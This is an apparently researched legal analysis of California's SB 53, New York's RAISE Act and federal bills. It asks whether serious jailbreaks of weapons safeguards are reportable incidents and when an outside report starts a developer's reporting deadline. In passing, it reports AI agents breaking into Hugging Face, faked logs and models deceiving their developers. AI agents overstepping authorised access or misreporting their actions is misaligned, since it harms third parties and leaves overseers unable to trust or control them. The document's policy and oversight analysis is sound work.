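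A small difference in the two bills' wording makes the bypass a stronger candidate for reporting under New York's text. SB 1047 covered an incident that increased the risk, so a developer could have replied that the researcher's discovery increased nothing, because the weakness had been in the model since its release. Under New York's wording, the incident needed only to provide evidence of an increased risk. A working transcript is such evidence, at least if the developer had previously believed its safeguards would hold.

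New York's unauthorised-use category might also have covered the jailbreak, but coverage would oddly depend on whether the researcher had permission. A researcher who breaks the developer's terms of use is arguably an unauthorised user, while someone who finds the same flaw in a paid bounty programme has permission. The control-failure category avoids this problem because the safeguards fail in the same way in both cases.

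In California, Senator Wiener announced on 9 July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was turning SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, based on the working group's recommendations. The amended bill made any unauthorised access to a model's weights reportable, even if nobody was injured. It also covered a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, without the condition about catastrophic risk that was added later. The faked logs in the Hugging Face case would probably have been reportable under that version.

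None of this would have covered the confirmed bypass, because SB 53 never included the control-failure category, even at its broadest. The committee wrote in July that SB 53 and the RAISE Act "similarly define" critical incidents, which was true of most categories but not of control failures, the category that matters for jailbreaks. California weakened its reporting rules in 2025 by dropping early notice of stolen weights and deceptive models, but Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had already eliminated the general category for failed safeguards.

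California briefly considered another kind of early warning. In July, Wiener agreed to an amendment that would have required a large developer to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed certain capability thresholds the developer had set. These thresholds mark the point at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The duty depended on what the model could do, which developers commonly test with some safeguards removed. A jailbreak would therefore have mattered only if it showed that the developer had underestimated its model.

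By September the list of reporting requirements no longer included the threshold duty. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, also lists concessions to the bill's opponents, which include limiting some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm" and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other business groups wanted further amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

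The final text widened the definition of "catastrophic risk" in one respect, by lowering the casualty figure from more than 100 people to more than 50. But the July text had also counted attacks that a model merely assisted, while the final text counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. For jailbreaks, that narrowing probably matters more than the lower casualty figure.

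New York then replaced its own definition with California's. It kept the 72-hour period and the "reasonable belief" trigger from the June 2025 text but dropped the incidents they had applied to. As a result, a short deadline written for warnings now applies to a definition that mostly covers disasters.

New York's legislature passed wording that fit a serious bypass well and then replaced it with wording that doesn't, which makes it harder to argue in court that the present laws already cover one. Judges often treat such a deletion as evidence that the change was deliberate, and a general statement of purpose in the findings is unlikely to outweigh that evidence. People who want earlier reports therefore need new legislation.

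### What each current proposal would change

Wiener argues in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, which would probably have covered both the confirmed bypass and the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the article. In 2025, however, Wiener presented the narrower approach as a strength. His statement to the committee that September described SB 53 as requiring reports of "carefully defined critical safety incidents". The two positions are compatible if SB 53 was the most he could get signed.

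Bores's June 2025 bill text would have required a developer to report a critical control failure within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Encode backed SB 53, which never included critical control failures as a reporting category. Support for SB 53 therefore does not imply support for reporting jailbreaks, although both positions belong to the same campaign.

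On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It defines a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

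The word "could" makes this a near-miss standard, because no one has to have been harmed. The definition is otherwise narrow, covering what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face and very little else. A model that explains how to make a pathogen has bypassed no one's security controls except, in a loose sense, its own developer's, and the researcher in the example found the flaw in a released product, so the confirmed bypass would still go unreported.

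OpenAI's request may also suit its commercial interests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes the company as saying its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. The possible benefit to OpenAI is a reason to look closely at the proposal's details, but it doesn't make early reporting a bad idea.

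The state's own plans also focus on loss of control. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and recommend possible changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. One change he asked the agency to consider was widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

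The order's preamble is broader than that item. Among the events that prompted the order, Newsom listed "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". Weapons safeguards are meant to prevent this kind of misuse, and a serious jailbreak makes it easier. Yet the item on incident reporting concerns only models that escape control. A law that followed the order closely would cover an AI agent that left its test environment and harmed no one, but not the confirmed weapons bypass, unless drafters stretched "out of control" to include a jailbroken chatbot.

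The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand safety incident reporting, have the state set baseline standards for AI companies, and let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor's summary does not specify which incidents the expanded duty would cover, so this is the one current proposal that might still cover jailbreaks. The legislature would have to pass a bill for the recommendations to take effect, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

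A broader reporting bill before Congress would replace the state rules instead of adding to them. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a larger draft called the Great American AI Act. Its sponsors want uniform national standards, including for incident reporting, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

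As introduced, the bill has four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require no harm. A developer would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, or loss of control of a model. This is close to the California text of July 2025, but with a shorter deadline and a much wider loss-of-control category. Neither text has a category for failed safeguards. The bill, like the state laws, doesn't define "loss of control", and an ordinary jailbreak probably doesn't qualify. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, it would displace the reporting rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and probably still wouldn't require a developer to report the confirmed bypass.

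It may not pass soon. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again in a House under new control. A separate House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). That requirement resembles the threshold duty that California dropped.

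Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment count Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, and New York's RAISE Act among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. If California widens its definition, other states may well copy that change too.

### Objections to a broader duty

None of these bills proposed making every jailbreak reportable, which would be absurd because jailbreaks are common and often minor. New York's June 2025 text required both a critical failure and demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. A jailbreak that gets a model to write something rude, or to find a software flaw that every scanner already detects, would have met neither condition. Jailbreaks that meet both are probably uncommon, since OpenAI would be unlikely to offer $50,000 for a biosafety jailbreak if it received a new one every week.

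Borderline cases are a bigger problem than minor ones. A company that faces a fine for staying silent and no penalty for reporting too much will tend to report when in doubt. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every report from a frontier developer, though it may choose whether to review reports from the public. But only a handful of companies train models this large. If every large developer reported 80 incidents a year, about as many as California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of hiding, the total would be a few hundred, which a properly staffed office could read.

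The state would still need a way to pick out the reports that matter. Singer and colleagues count triage, or how the state sorts and prioritises incident information, among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. SB 53 already contains a template for less urgent cases. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Legislators could require a similar periodic list of confirmed bypasses and keep the short deadlines for the few that threaten mass casualties.

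The concern about secrecy is harder to dismiss. A state office that collected working methods for getting weapons advice out of chatbots would be an attractive target for hackers and foreign governments. California exempts the reports from public records requests, but that doesn't protect them from theft. SB 53 requires Cal OES to limit access to reports about internal use to staff who need them. According to the committee's summary, that requirement doesn't cover reports about released products, where most jailbreaks are found.

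The best answer is to leave the method out of the report. The four facts a report must contain today do not include the prompt or the transcript, and a developer could describe a bypass as "a reliable way to obtain expert help with a biological weapon, found on Monday and not yet fixed" without explaining how it works. This would keep the dangerous details private, but officials would have to take the developer's word about how serious the problem was.

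The remaining difficulty is defining "serious". Neither SB 1047 nor the June 2025 RAISE Act defined a critical failure, and Anthropic's draft severity scale doesn't cover weapons. Two competent teams could grade the same weapons transcript differently. But the current laws already require a similar judgement. To decide whether a deceptive model is reportable, a developer must determine whether its behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is no easier to measure than a critical failure of controls. If developers can apply that test to deception, they can probably apply it to a bypass too.

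Legislators could also base a more concrete test on the frameworks that large developers must already publish, which set out the thresholds at which they consider a model's abilities dangerous and the safeguards they apply in response. A bypass would be reportable if it defeated a safeguard that the developer's framework relies on for a model above one of those thresholds. The confirmed weapons bypass would probably qualify, but a minor jailbreak would not. However, companies write their own frameworks, and a vague one would lead to fewer reports. A broader reporting duty might also make some companies less willing to investigate what outsiders send them.

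Critics can fairly ask what the state would do with an early report. Cal OES cannot make a developer fix a model under SB 53. It could warn law enforcement, or tell other developers whose models might have the same weakness, and either might prevent an attack. It could also overreact, as the federal government arguably did with the Fable 5 report. If California adopts the November recommendations and gains the power to order a shutdown, early notice of a real weapons bypass would be much more useful, but the state could also do much more harm by acting hastily on a doubtful report.

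## When an outside report counts as the developer's knowledge

Suppose an outside researcher writes to a developer on Monday 4 January 2027, three days after the RAISE Act takes effect. The researcher alleges that someone used a jailbreak to get expert help from the developer's model in making a chemical weapon, and that the attack that followed seriously injured 60 people. On Thursday 7 January, the developer's staff find conversations in the company's logs that support the allegation. On Tuesday 12 January, after further checks, the company confirms it.

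The attack falls under the harm part of the definition in both laws, so the developer must report it. The deadline depends on which of three events started the reporting period.

| Event that starts the period | Date | California report due | New York report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer receives the allegation | 4 January | 19 January | 7 January |
| The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 7 January | 22 January | 10 January |
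| The developer confirms the incident | 12 January | 27 January | 15 January |

All of these dates are interpretations. Neither state's regulator appears to have published a rule or guidance on the point, and the two statutes use different words.

### What "discovering" means in California

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, but does not define "discovering". A September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis describes the period as 15 days "of the incident", which would start it on the day of the attack. That is probably a loose summary, because the bill refers to discovery, and a period that ran from the attack could end before anyone had told the developer about it.

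The best argument for starting the deadline when the developer receives the report is that people often discover things by being told. Someone who reads a letter about a fire at their cabin has discovered the fire, even if they haven't gone to look. SB 53 also lets a developer amend its report if it "discovers information" after filing, so legislators must have expected some first reports to be incomplete. The bill's findings, which CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* quotes in part, stress "timely reporting of critical safety incidents".

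But the 15 days would then start on 4 January only if the allegation was true, which nobody would know that day. A developer could protect itself only by treating every serious allegation as true. It would also be odd to say that the cabin's owner had discovered a fire if they reasonably thought the letter was a prank.

California's data-breach statute, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, is further evidence against this reading. It requires a business to tell affected customers within 30 calendar days of "discovery or notification" of a breach, while SB 53 mentions only discovery. If being notified were always a kind of discovery, the words "or notification" would be redundant.

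Starting the 15 days on confirmation fits the word "discover" better, since discovering something usually means knowing it, and on 7 January the developer has only good evidence. The amendment provision also supports this reading. It refers to discovering "information about" an incident, while the 15 days run from discovering the incident itself, which suggests that the two are different. A developer must give the reasons an incident qualifies, and it may not know them until it has investigated. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million, so it could also argue that a court should read an unclear penalty provision in its favour.

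But legislators didn't write "determining" or "confirming", even though they had a familiar model in the federal car-defect rule, whose deadline runs from the carmaker's determination. The contrast between an incident and information about it may also be accidental, because the amendment provision only concerns what a developer learns after its first report. And if only confirmation counts, a company can delay its deadline by keeping its investigation open.

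Under the middle reading, a developer discovers an incident once it has found facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe one has occurred. In the example, the search of the logs on 7 January produces those facts. The developer must have found something, as the ordinary meaning of "discovering" implies, but it can't wait until it is certain. The weakness of this reading is that SB 53 contains no reasonable-belief test. New York's legislators copied much of the section but replaced "discovering" with an explicit reasonable-belief test for the ordinary deadline, so a developer could argue that "discovering" must mean something different. But New York's 2026 wording is weak evidence of what California's legislators meant in 2025.

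The middle reading is probably the best of the three for California, though not by much. A developer that waited until 27 January would have a respectable argument, but it would be the first to test it, and the case would involve 60 injured people.

### New York's two starting points

New York's text leaves much less room for delay. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the developer must report within 72 hours of "a determination" that an incident has occurred or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

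If the 72 hours began only when the developer made a determination, a company could read the damning conversations on 7 January, mark the case "under review" and let its lawyers argue for a month about whether the model's help was really expert-level before the period started. The second starting point prevents this because it depends on what the company has learned and what a reasonable person would conclude from it, so the 72 hours can begin even if the company declines to draw that conclusion.

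Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. This weighs against reading "or" as letting the developer choose which event starts the 72 hours. Under that reading, the developer in the example could wait for its determination on 12 January and file on the 15th. The reasonable-belief clause would then have no effect, since a developer could always avoid it by waiting.

If the deadline runs from the earlier event, the determination clause has only a limited effect, because a company that has made a determination will nearly always have had grounds for a reasonable belief already. The clause matters when a company concludes on thin evidence that an incident has occurred and later claims that the evidence was insufficient. It also gives the state a date that is easy to prove.

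The Act's history supports the stricter reading. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes an earlier version, in which the 72 hours ran from when the developer learned of the incident or had enough information for a reasonable belief. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reproduces Governor Hochul's December 2025 signing memo, which describes the agreed changes to the Act. In the memo, the 72 hours run from the developer having "made or reached the determination", and reasonable belief is not mentioned.

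The replacement bill introduced that January changed "learning of" the incident to "determination" but kept the reasonable-belief clause. The memo was only a summary, and Hochul may never have meant to drop the clause. But anyone relying on the memo, or on a law firm's comparison table from that month, would think a developer controlled its own deadline.

The memo also said that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The final reporting section has no such provision, but a developer could presumably describe those limits anyway, because the section doesn't require certainty.

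DFS already enforces a similar deadline under its cybersecurity regulation, which requires banks and insurers to report certain incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity. Unlike the wording of the cybersecurity regulation, the RAISE Act's reasonable-belief clause lets DFS use a company's records to establish when the deadline started, without having to show when the company decided that an incident had occurred.

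Federal securities regulators addressed the same weakness differently. A public company must disclose a material cyberattack within four business days of determining that it is material, and must make that determination "without unreasonable delay". New York's Act has no equivalent phrase, so it relies on the reasonable-belief clause alone to prevent such delay.

Gluck is right that this clause can require a report before anyone has confirmed harm. But she also writes in her comparison that New York requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. The 2026 text dropped that phrase, which came from the June 2025 definition, so a developer can't use it to argue for a higher standard of proof.

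### What "learning facts" requires

The clause is partly subjective, because the developer must actually have learned some facts, and partly objective, because whether those facts are sufficient depends on how a reasonable person would judge them. A company therefore can't rely on its own staff having been unusually hard to convince.

The facts also have to support a belief that an *incident* occurred, which requires more than a jailbreak. In the example, a reasonable person would need grounds to believe that the attack seriously injured more than 50 people, that the attackers used this developer's model, and that the model gave expert-level help that contributed materially. News coverage may establish the injuries within hours. An outside report is most likely to be weak on the connection to the model, which is much harder to establish.

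If the 4 January message is a **bare allegation**, a single sentence blaming the model for the attack, the developer has learned that someone is making this claim, but the message gives little reason to believe it. When police seek a search warrant based on an informant's tip, New York courts applying *People v. Griminger* (1988) ask whether the informant is reliable and how the informant came to know. A single anonymous sentence establishes neither. A court might accept weaker evidence for an incident report, because a mistaken search intrudes on someone's home, while a mistaken report causes a developer some paperwork and embarrassment.

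Even a bare allegation can be enough when the developer already knows the other relevant facts. Suppose it had banned an account in December for persistent questions about a particular nerve agent, and newspapers now report that the attackers used the same agent. With the email, the company might then have enough for a reasonable belief on 4 January. The clause doesn't require the facts to come from a single source, or from the outsider at all.

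**A report with logs.** Logs are much stronger evidence, but their value depends on what they record. A transcript of the researcher's own test shows that the jailbreak works, but not whether the attackers used it. A copy of the attackers' conversation, with account details and dates from before the attack, is evidence that they did. Someone could fabricate such a file, but the developer can compare it with its own records. If the details are specific and the instructions match what investigators have said publicly about the weapon, the facts may be sufficient for a reasonable belief as soon as a competent person reads them. New York's deadline would then run from the receipt date in the table, and the report would be due on 7 January.

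A researcher who has sent the company ten accurate jailbreak reports deserves to be believed about an eleventh jailbreak. That record is much weaker evidence about an attack, because being able to get around safeguards doesn't mean the researcher knows what a group of criminals typed into a chatbot. A hospital toxicologist or a police investigator with no record of finding jailbreaks might be a better source on that. A good record should therefore make the developer look at an alleged attack quickly, but it seldom establishes the facts of the attack unless the researcher explains how they know them.

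The word "learning" also leaves a gap for evidence that the developer holds but has not examined. The developer's servers held the attackers' conversations before the researcher wrote, but it would be strange to say that a company has learned everything in its logs, which may contain billions of messages that no employee has read. New York's clause covers facts that the developer has learned and failed to act on but, on its face, not facts that it would have learned if it had looked.

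Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who would have had it after reasonable inquiry. Suppose competent staff would have searched the logs by 5 January, two days before the developer did. Under a constructive-knowledge rule, New York's report would be due on 8 January and California's on 20 January. Neither state's law expressly contains such a rule. A court could read one into California's "discovering" more easily than into New York's "learning facts", because other areas of law have long counted constructive knowledge as discovery.

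### How other laws define discovery

California's courts have dealt with the word "discover" most often in lawsuits over old injuries. A person normally has a fixed time to sue, but under the state's discovery rule that time may not start until the person discovers the claim. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman blamed her injuries on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She had suspected wrongdoing for years but didn't know which company had made the drug. The California Supreme Court held that she had sued too late, because the time to sue starts when a person suspects, or should suspect, that someone has wronged them. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), the court added that the time doesn't start until a reasonable investigation would have revealed the basis for the claim.

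Applied to the example, this rule would probably start the 15 days on 4 January, since a specific allegation of mass injury is enough to raise suspicion and supporting evidence was available. But courts can start the period that early because a claimant who becomes suspicious typically has a year or more to investigate before suing, whereas a developer has only 15 days to report. The cases are therefore good authority that "discovering" can include constructive knowledge in California, but not that mere suspicion should start a reporting deadline. A developer could also point out that SB 53 doesn't mention reasonable diligence, unlike some discovery rules, such as the one in the state's medical malpractice statute. The omission isn't decisive, because courts have read a duty to inquire into the state's fraud statute, which refers only to "discovery".

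The federal health-privacy rule resembles SB 53 more closely because it concerns an organisation's duty to report. Hospitals and insurers must notify patients of a data breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. Under 45 CFR 164.404, an organisation discovers a breach on the first day it knows of the breach, or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule in 2009, it explained that the 60 days start when the organisation knows of the incident, even if it hasn't yet worked out whether the incident legally counts as a breach.

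The health rule is the best evidence that a reporting deadline can run from discovery without waiting for confirmation. It is weaker evidence that SB 53's deadline does, because the health rule states the diligence standard and SB 53 does not. A developer would argue that legislators who wanted constructive knowledge to count could have copied a well-known federal text. The health rule also allows four times as long to report, which makes an early start less of a burden.

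European data-protection law also sets a 72-hour deadline, but its wording differs from New York's. An organisation that controls personal data must, where feasible, report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board interprets this as having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. Under the guidelines, an organisation that receives a tip from an individual or a newspaper may carry out a short investigation, during which it doesn't yet count as aware. But if an outsider sends it clear evidence of the breach, it counts as aware at once.

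That distinction between a tip and clear evidence is the most useful part of the guidelines for New York to borrow, because it explains why a bare allegation and a report with authenticated logs should have different effects. The European standard may not transfer, because a reasonable degree of certainty sounds more demanding than a reasonable belief. A developer that waited for that certainty in New York might wait too long. The guidelines also have no legal force in either state.

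The EU's newer product-security law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. An outside report of an unexploited flaw therefore starts none of these periods, much as on the narrow view of SB 53. Because the EU reports are staged, starting the deadline early is also more reasonable than it would be in New York, where the first report must already explain why the incident qualifies.

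The closest match for New York's wording is in CIRCIA, a 2022 US federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. It sets a 72-hour deadline that runs from when the affected organisation "reasonably believes" that an attack has occurred. In its 2024 proposal for rules under that law, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accepted that an organisation might need some preliminary analysis, usually taking hours, before it had a reasonable belief. New York's test is, if anything, stricter, because it refers to facts that would justify the belief, whether or not anyone at the company holds it.

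These comparisons mostly support the middle reading, though they differ on whether the developer is responsible for evidence it could have found but didn't. None supports a general rule that receiving a report is enough to establish knowledge, although the limitation cases come close.

### Whose knowledge counts

The first person at a company to read an outside report may have little contact with anyone authorised to file with a regulator. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a rule for when an employee's knowledge counts as the developer's. The health-privacy rule, by contrast, treats an organisation as knowing whatever any member of its workforce or any of its agents, other than the person who committed the breach, knows or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence.

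Without a special rule, courts would probably turn first to ordinary agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats a company as having notice of whatever its agent has notice of and should, using ordinary care, pass on. New York's courts similarly presume that a company knows what its agents learn while acting within the scope of their work. A court might hesitate to apply these principles mechanically, since they developed mainly to settle disputes between companies and the people who deal with them.

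The clearest case for attributing knowledge to the developer is a junior triager, whose job is to read jailbreak reports and pass on credible ones, such as a report of a chemical attack. If the triager misjudges the evidence and closes the ticket on 4 January, New York's objective test still applies, and the reporting period may have started even though nobody senior heard of the report. CISA's proposal similarly expected subject-matter experts to form the reasonable belief without waiting for executives.

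The case is harder if the same email goes to a billing agent by mistake. The agent may not understand it, but any employee ought to pass on a message about 60 injured people. The developer could argue that it learned nothing useful until the email reached someone able to assess it, but that argument would weaken each day the email sat in the wrong queue.

If the Hugging Face break-in had been reportable, the first dispute would have been about what OpenAI's on-call staff knew from the early warning, and whether the facts they had were enough to start the reporting deadline.

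**A bounty contractor.** Suppose the developer pays a bounty platform to screen submissions and forward the serious ones. Whether the platform's knowledge counts as the developer's depends on whether the platform acts as its agent, and calling it an "independent contractor" in the contract won't settle that. A reviewer who follows the developer's instructions and decides on its behalf which reports to forward looks much like an agent. If so, the reporting period could start when the reviewer reads convincing evidence, before any of the developer's employees have seen it.

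European guidance is more lenient on this point. When an outside firm processes data for an organisation, the organisation counts as aware once the firm has told it. This rule is clearer, but it works partly because European law separately requires the firm to report breaches to its client without undue delay. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put no such duty on a bounty platform.

A researcher who submits a report doesn't normally become the developer's agent by accepting a reward or signing a non-disclosure agreement. Otherwise the developer would count as knowing about a flaw from the moment the researcher found it, possibly weeks before the researcher reported it.

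If a report arrives in an automated inbox, the better view is that the period cannot start until a person reads it. The two AI laws depend on discovering, determining or learning, and a server that accepts an email does not learn or discover anything in the ordinary sense. Agency law recognises formal notification, which can take effect when a message reaches an address that a company has set up to receive it, but neither AI law has a provision that treats delivery as notice. A court that accepted constructive knowledge might put the date earlier, at the point when a reasonably run company would have read the message.

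Developers may soon have AI systems read their inboxes, if they don't already. A system might label an email "credible mass-casualty report" and put it at the top of a queue that nobody opens for four days. Agency law offers little guidance on whether the developer knew about the report during that time, because software is not legally an agent. The delay would still be awkward to explain to a regulator, because the company built the system to flag important reports for its staff and the system had flagged this one.

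If the head of safety reads the logs and believes them, hardly anyone would dispute that the developer knows. That executive may also be the natural person to make a *determination*, and the company's safety framework can specify who makes it. But the framework can't change New York's other starting point for the deadline. If the developer's analysts have the facts on 7 January and the executive returns from holiday on the 12th, the report is still due on the 10th.

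The RAISE Act requires a large developer to name three contacts when it registers with the state. The main contact handles inquiries from the DFS office and other government bodies, according to the New York State Legislature's text. The Act doesn't make that person responsible for outsiders' reports, and nothing suggests that only the main contact's knowledge counts as the developer's.

An outsider can also report directly to the state through either law's public channel. Telling Cal OES or the DFS office doesn't tell the developer, so it shouldn't start the developer's reporting period. But if the researcher sends the same report to the developer and the state on the same day, the state will have a dated copy of what the developer received. That would make it harder for the company to claim later that the first message was too vague to act on. Gluck notes that public reporting may worry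 developers because the claims are unverified. Officials don't have to review those claims, so some may go unread.

### No official answer yet

As of early December 2026, neither Cal OES nor the DFS office appears to have explained what starts its reporting period. Cal OES's rulemaking power under SB 53's reporting section is limited to designating equivalent federal requirements. It could still publish informal guidance on what "discovering" means, but a binding answer would more likely come from a court or the legislature.

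New York's office is better placed to settle the question because it can issue regulations implementing the Act, including extra reporting requirements and information about what happens after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office is very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first appointment in September. Now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), it opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the public will be able to report incidents once the law is in effect, but the quoted statement doesn't address what a developer must do with the same information.

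The attorney general's reading may matter sooner than the regulator's, because her office brings the civil cases. On 17 November, Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If the unit investigated the developer in the example, it would probably ask for the January emails, the triage notes and the record of who opened the logs on the 7th.

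On the best reading of New York's law, the developer's report is due on Sunday, 10 January, assuming the first message contained no strong evidence. New York's General Construction Law moves some weekend deadlines to the next business day, but it refers to periods counted from a day, and it is unclear whether a 72-hour period qualifies. Relying on that extension would be unwise, since the reporting form is so short.

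The uncertainty in California's law matters less once both laws are in force, because even New York's latest possible deadline, 15 January, falls before California's earliest, 19 January. Kilpatrick Townsend expects companies to design their incident procedures around New York's shorter period. A developer that has written New York's report already has the four facts that California requires and can send them to Cal OES the same day. The meaning of "discovering" would then matter mainly for incidents that developers learned of in 2026, for models with no connection to New York, and for companies that have already missed New York's deadline.

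## How long a developer may spend verifying a report

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits how long a developer may spend investigating an outside report. California's reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, and New York's, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), both start the deadline based on what the developer knows. A developer can therefore spend months on a report that turns out to describe no incident without missing either deadline. If the report is true, checking it usually produces the facts that start New York's 72 hours and, on the most likely reading of "discovering", California's 15 days.

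The developer in the January example took three days to find the attackers' conversations and eight to confirm the allegation. Both times are probably short, given how much can go wrong while verifying a report.

### From a flaw to an incident

Someone at the developer first has to acknowledge the report, record when it arrived, and ask the sender for anything missing. An automatic reply can log the time, but it won't detect a transcript that stops halfway through. An anonymous sender may never answer follow-up questions.

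Staff then try to reproduce the bypass by sending the same prompts to the same model. One failed attempt proves little, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, ten separate attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and staff need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works one time in 50, they need 149.

They may also be testing the wrong system. The developer may have changed the model or its classifiers since the report, and a model can behave differently in the developer's own app than in another company's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most of the reporting forms either collect only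 the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

If the bypass works, someone has to judge whether the answer would help an attacker. A fluent answer about nerve agents can contain mistakes that only a chemist would notice. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early bounty in which a universal jailbreak counted as successful only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An unsolicited transcript comes with no such test, so the developer needs a specialist to assess it, and may not want many people to read it.

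Verifying a report of a cyber jailbreak also takes specialists, because only someone who knows the field can tell which outputs work. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if an expert must pick the few working outputs from many bad ones.

A developer that has done all this has proved that a flaw exists. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw a similar line between conditions and events, though they also count near misses as incidents. A successful test in January can't show that anyone used the jailbreak in December, or what they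 did with the answer.

Evidence of that has to come from usage records and from outside the company. Staff search for conversations that used the jailbreak, but a search for the exact prompt will miss reworded versions, so they may need to search for dangerous answers instead. Privacy rules can limit which employees read users' conversations and how long the company keeps them. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their conversations. Someone may therefore have used the jailbreak even if a search finds nothing.

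The last step is tracing the harm to the model. Staff compare account details, dates and instructions with what investigators know about the attack, but the police may hold most of that evidence and decline to share it. Whether the model's help "materially" contributed to the harm could remain in dispute until a criminal trial. A developer that waited to be certain might wait years, which is a good reason to doubt that either state's deadline depends on certainty.

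When a report alleges an attack, staff should search the logs before they try to reproduce the bypass, or at the same time. Reproducing the bypass first makes sense for a bounty, because the reward depends on it. But suppose the developer in the January example had happened to fix the bypass when it updated a classifier in December. Its staff could have spent a week failing to reproduce the bypass and then closed the ticket on a real incident.

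A report of a model deceiving its developer needs to be handled differently, because if staff build a test to make the model repeat the behaviour, anything they see may fall under the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit it. The test may help explain what happened, but the record of what the model did during ordinary work is the evidence that matters.

### What bounty programmes publish

Little public data exists on how long developers take to verify jailbreak reports. In its bounty policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and evaluate findings "promptly", but it sets no deadline for validating them. For security flaws, the company requires a working proof of concept and may close false or theoretical reports written by AI. The policy doesn't specify whether those rules apply to jailbreak reports.

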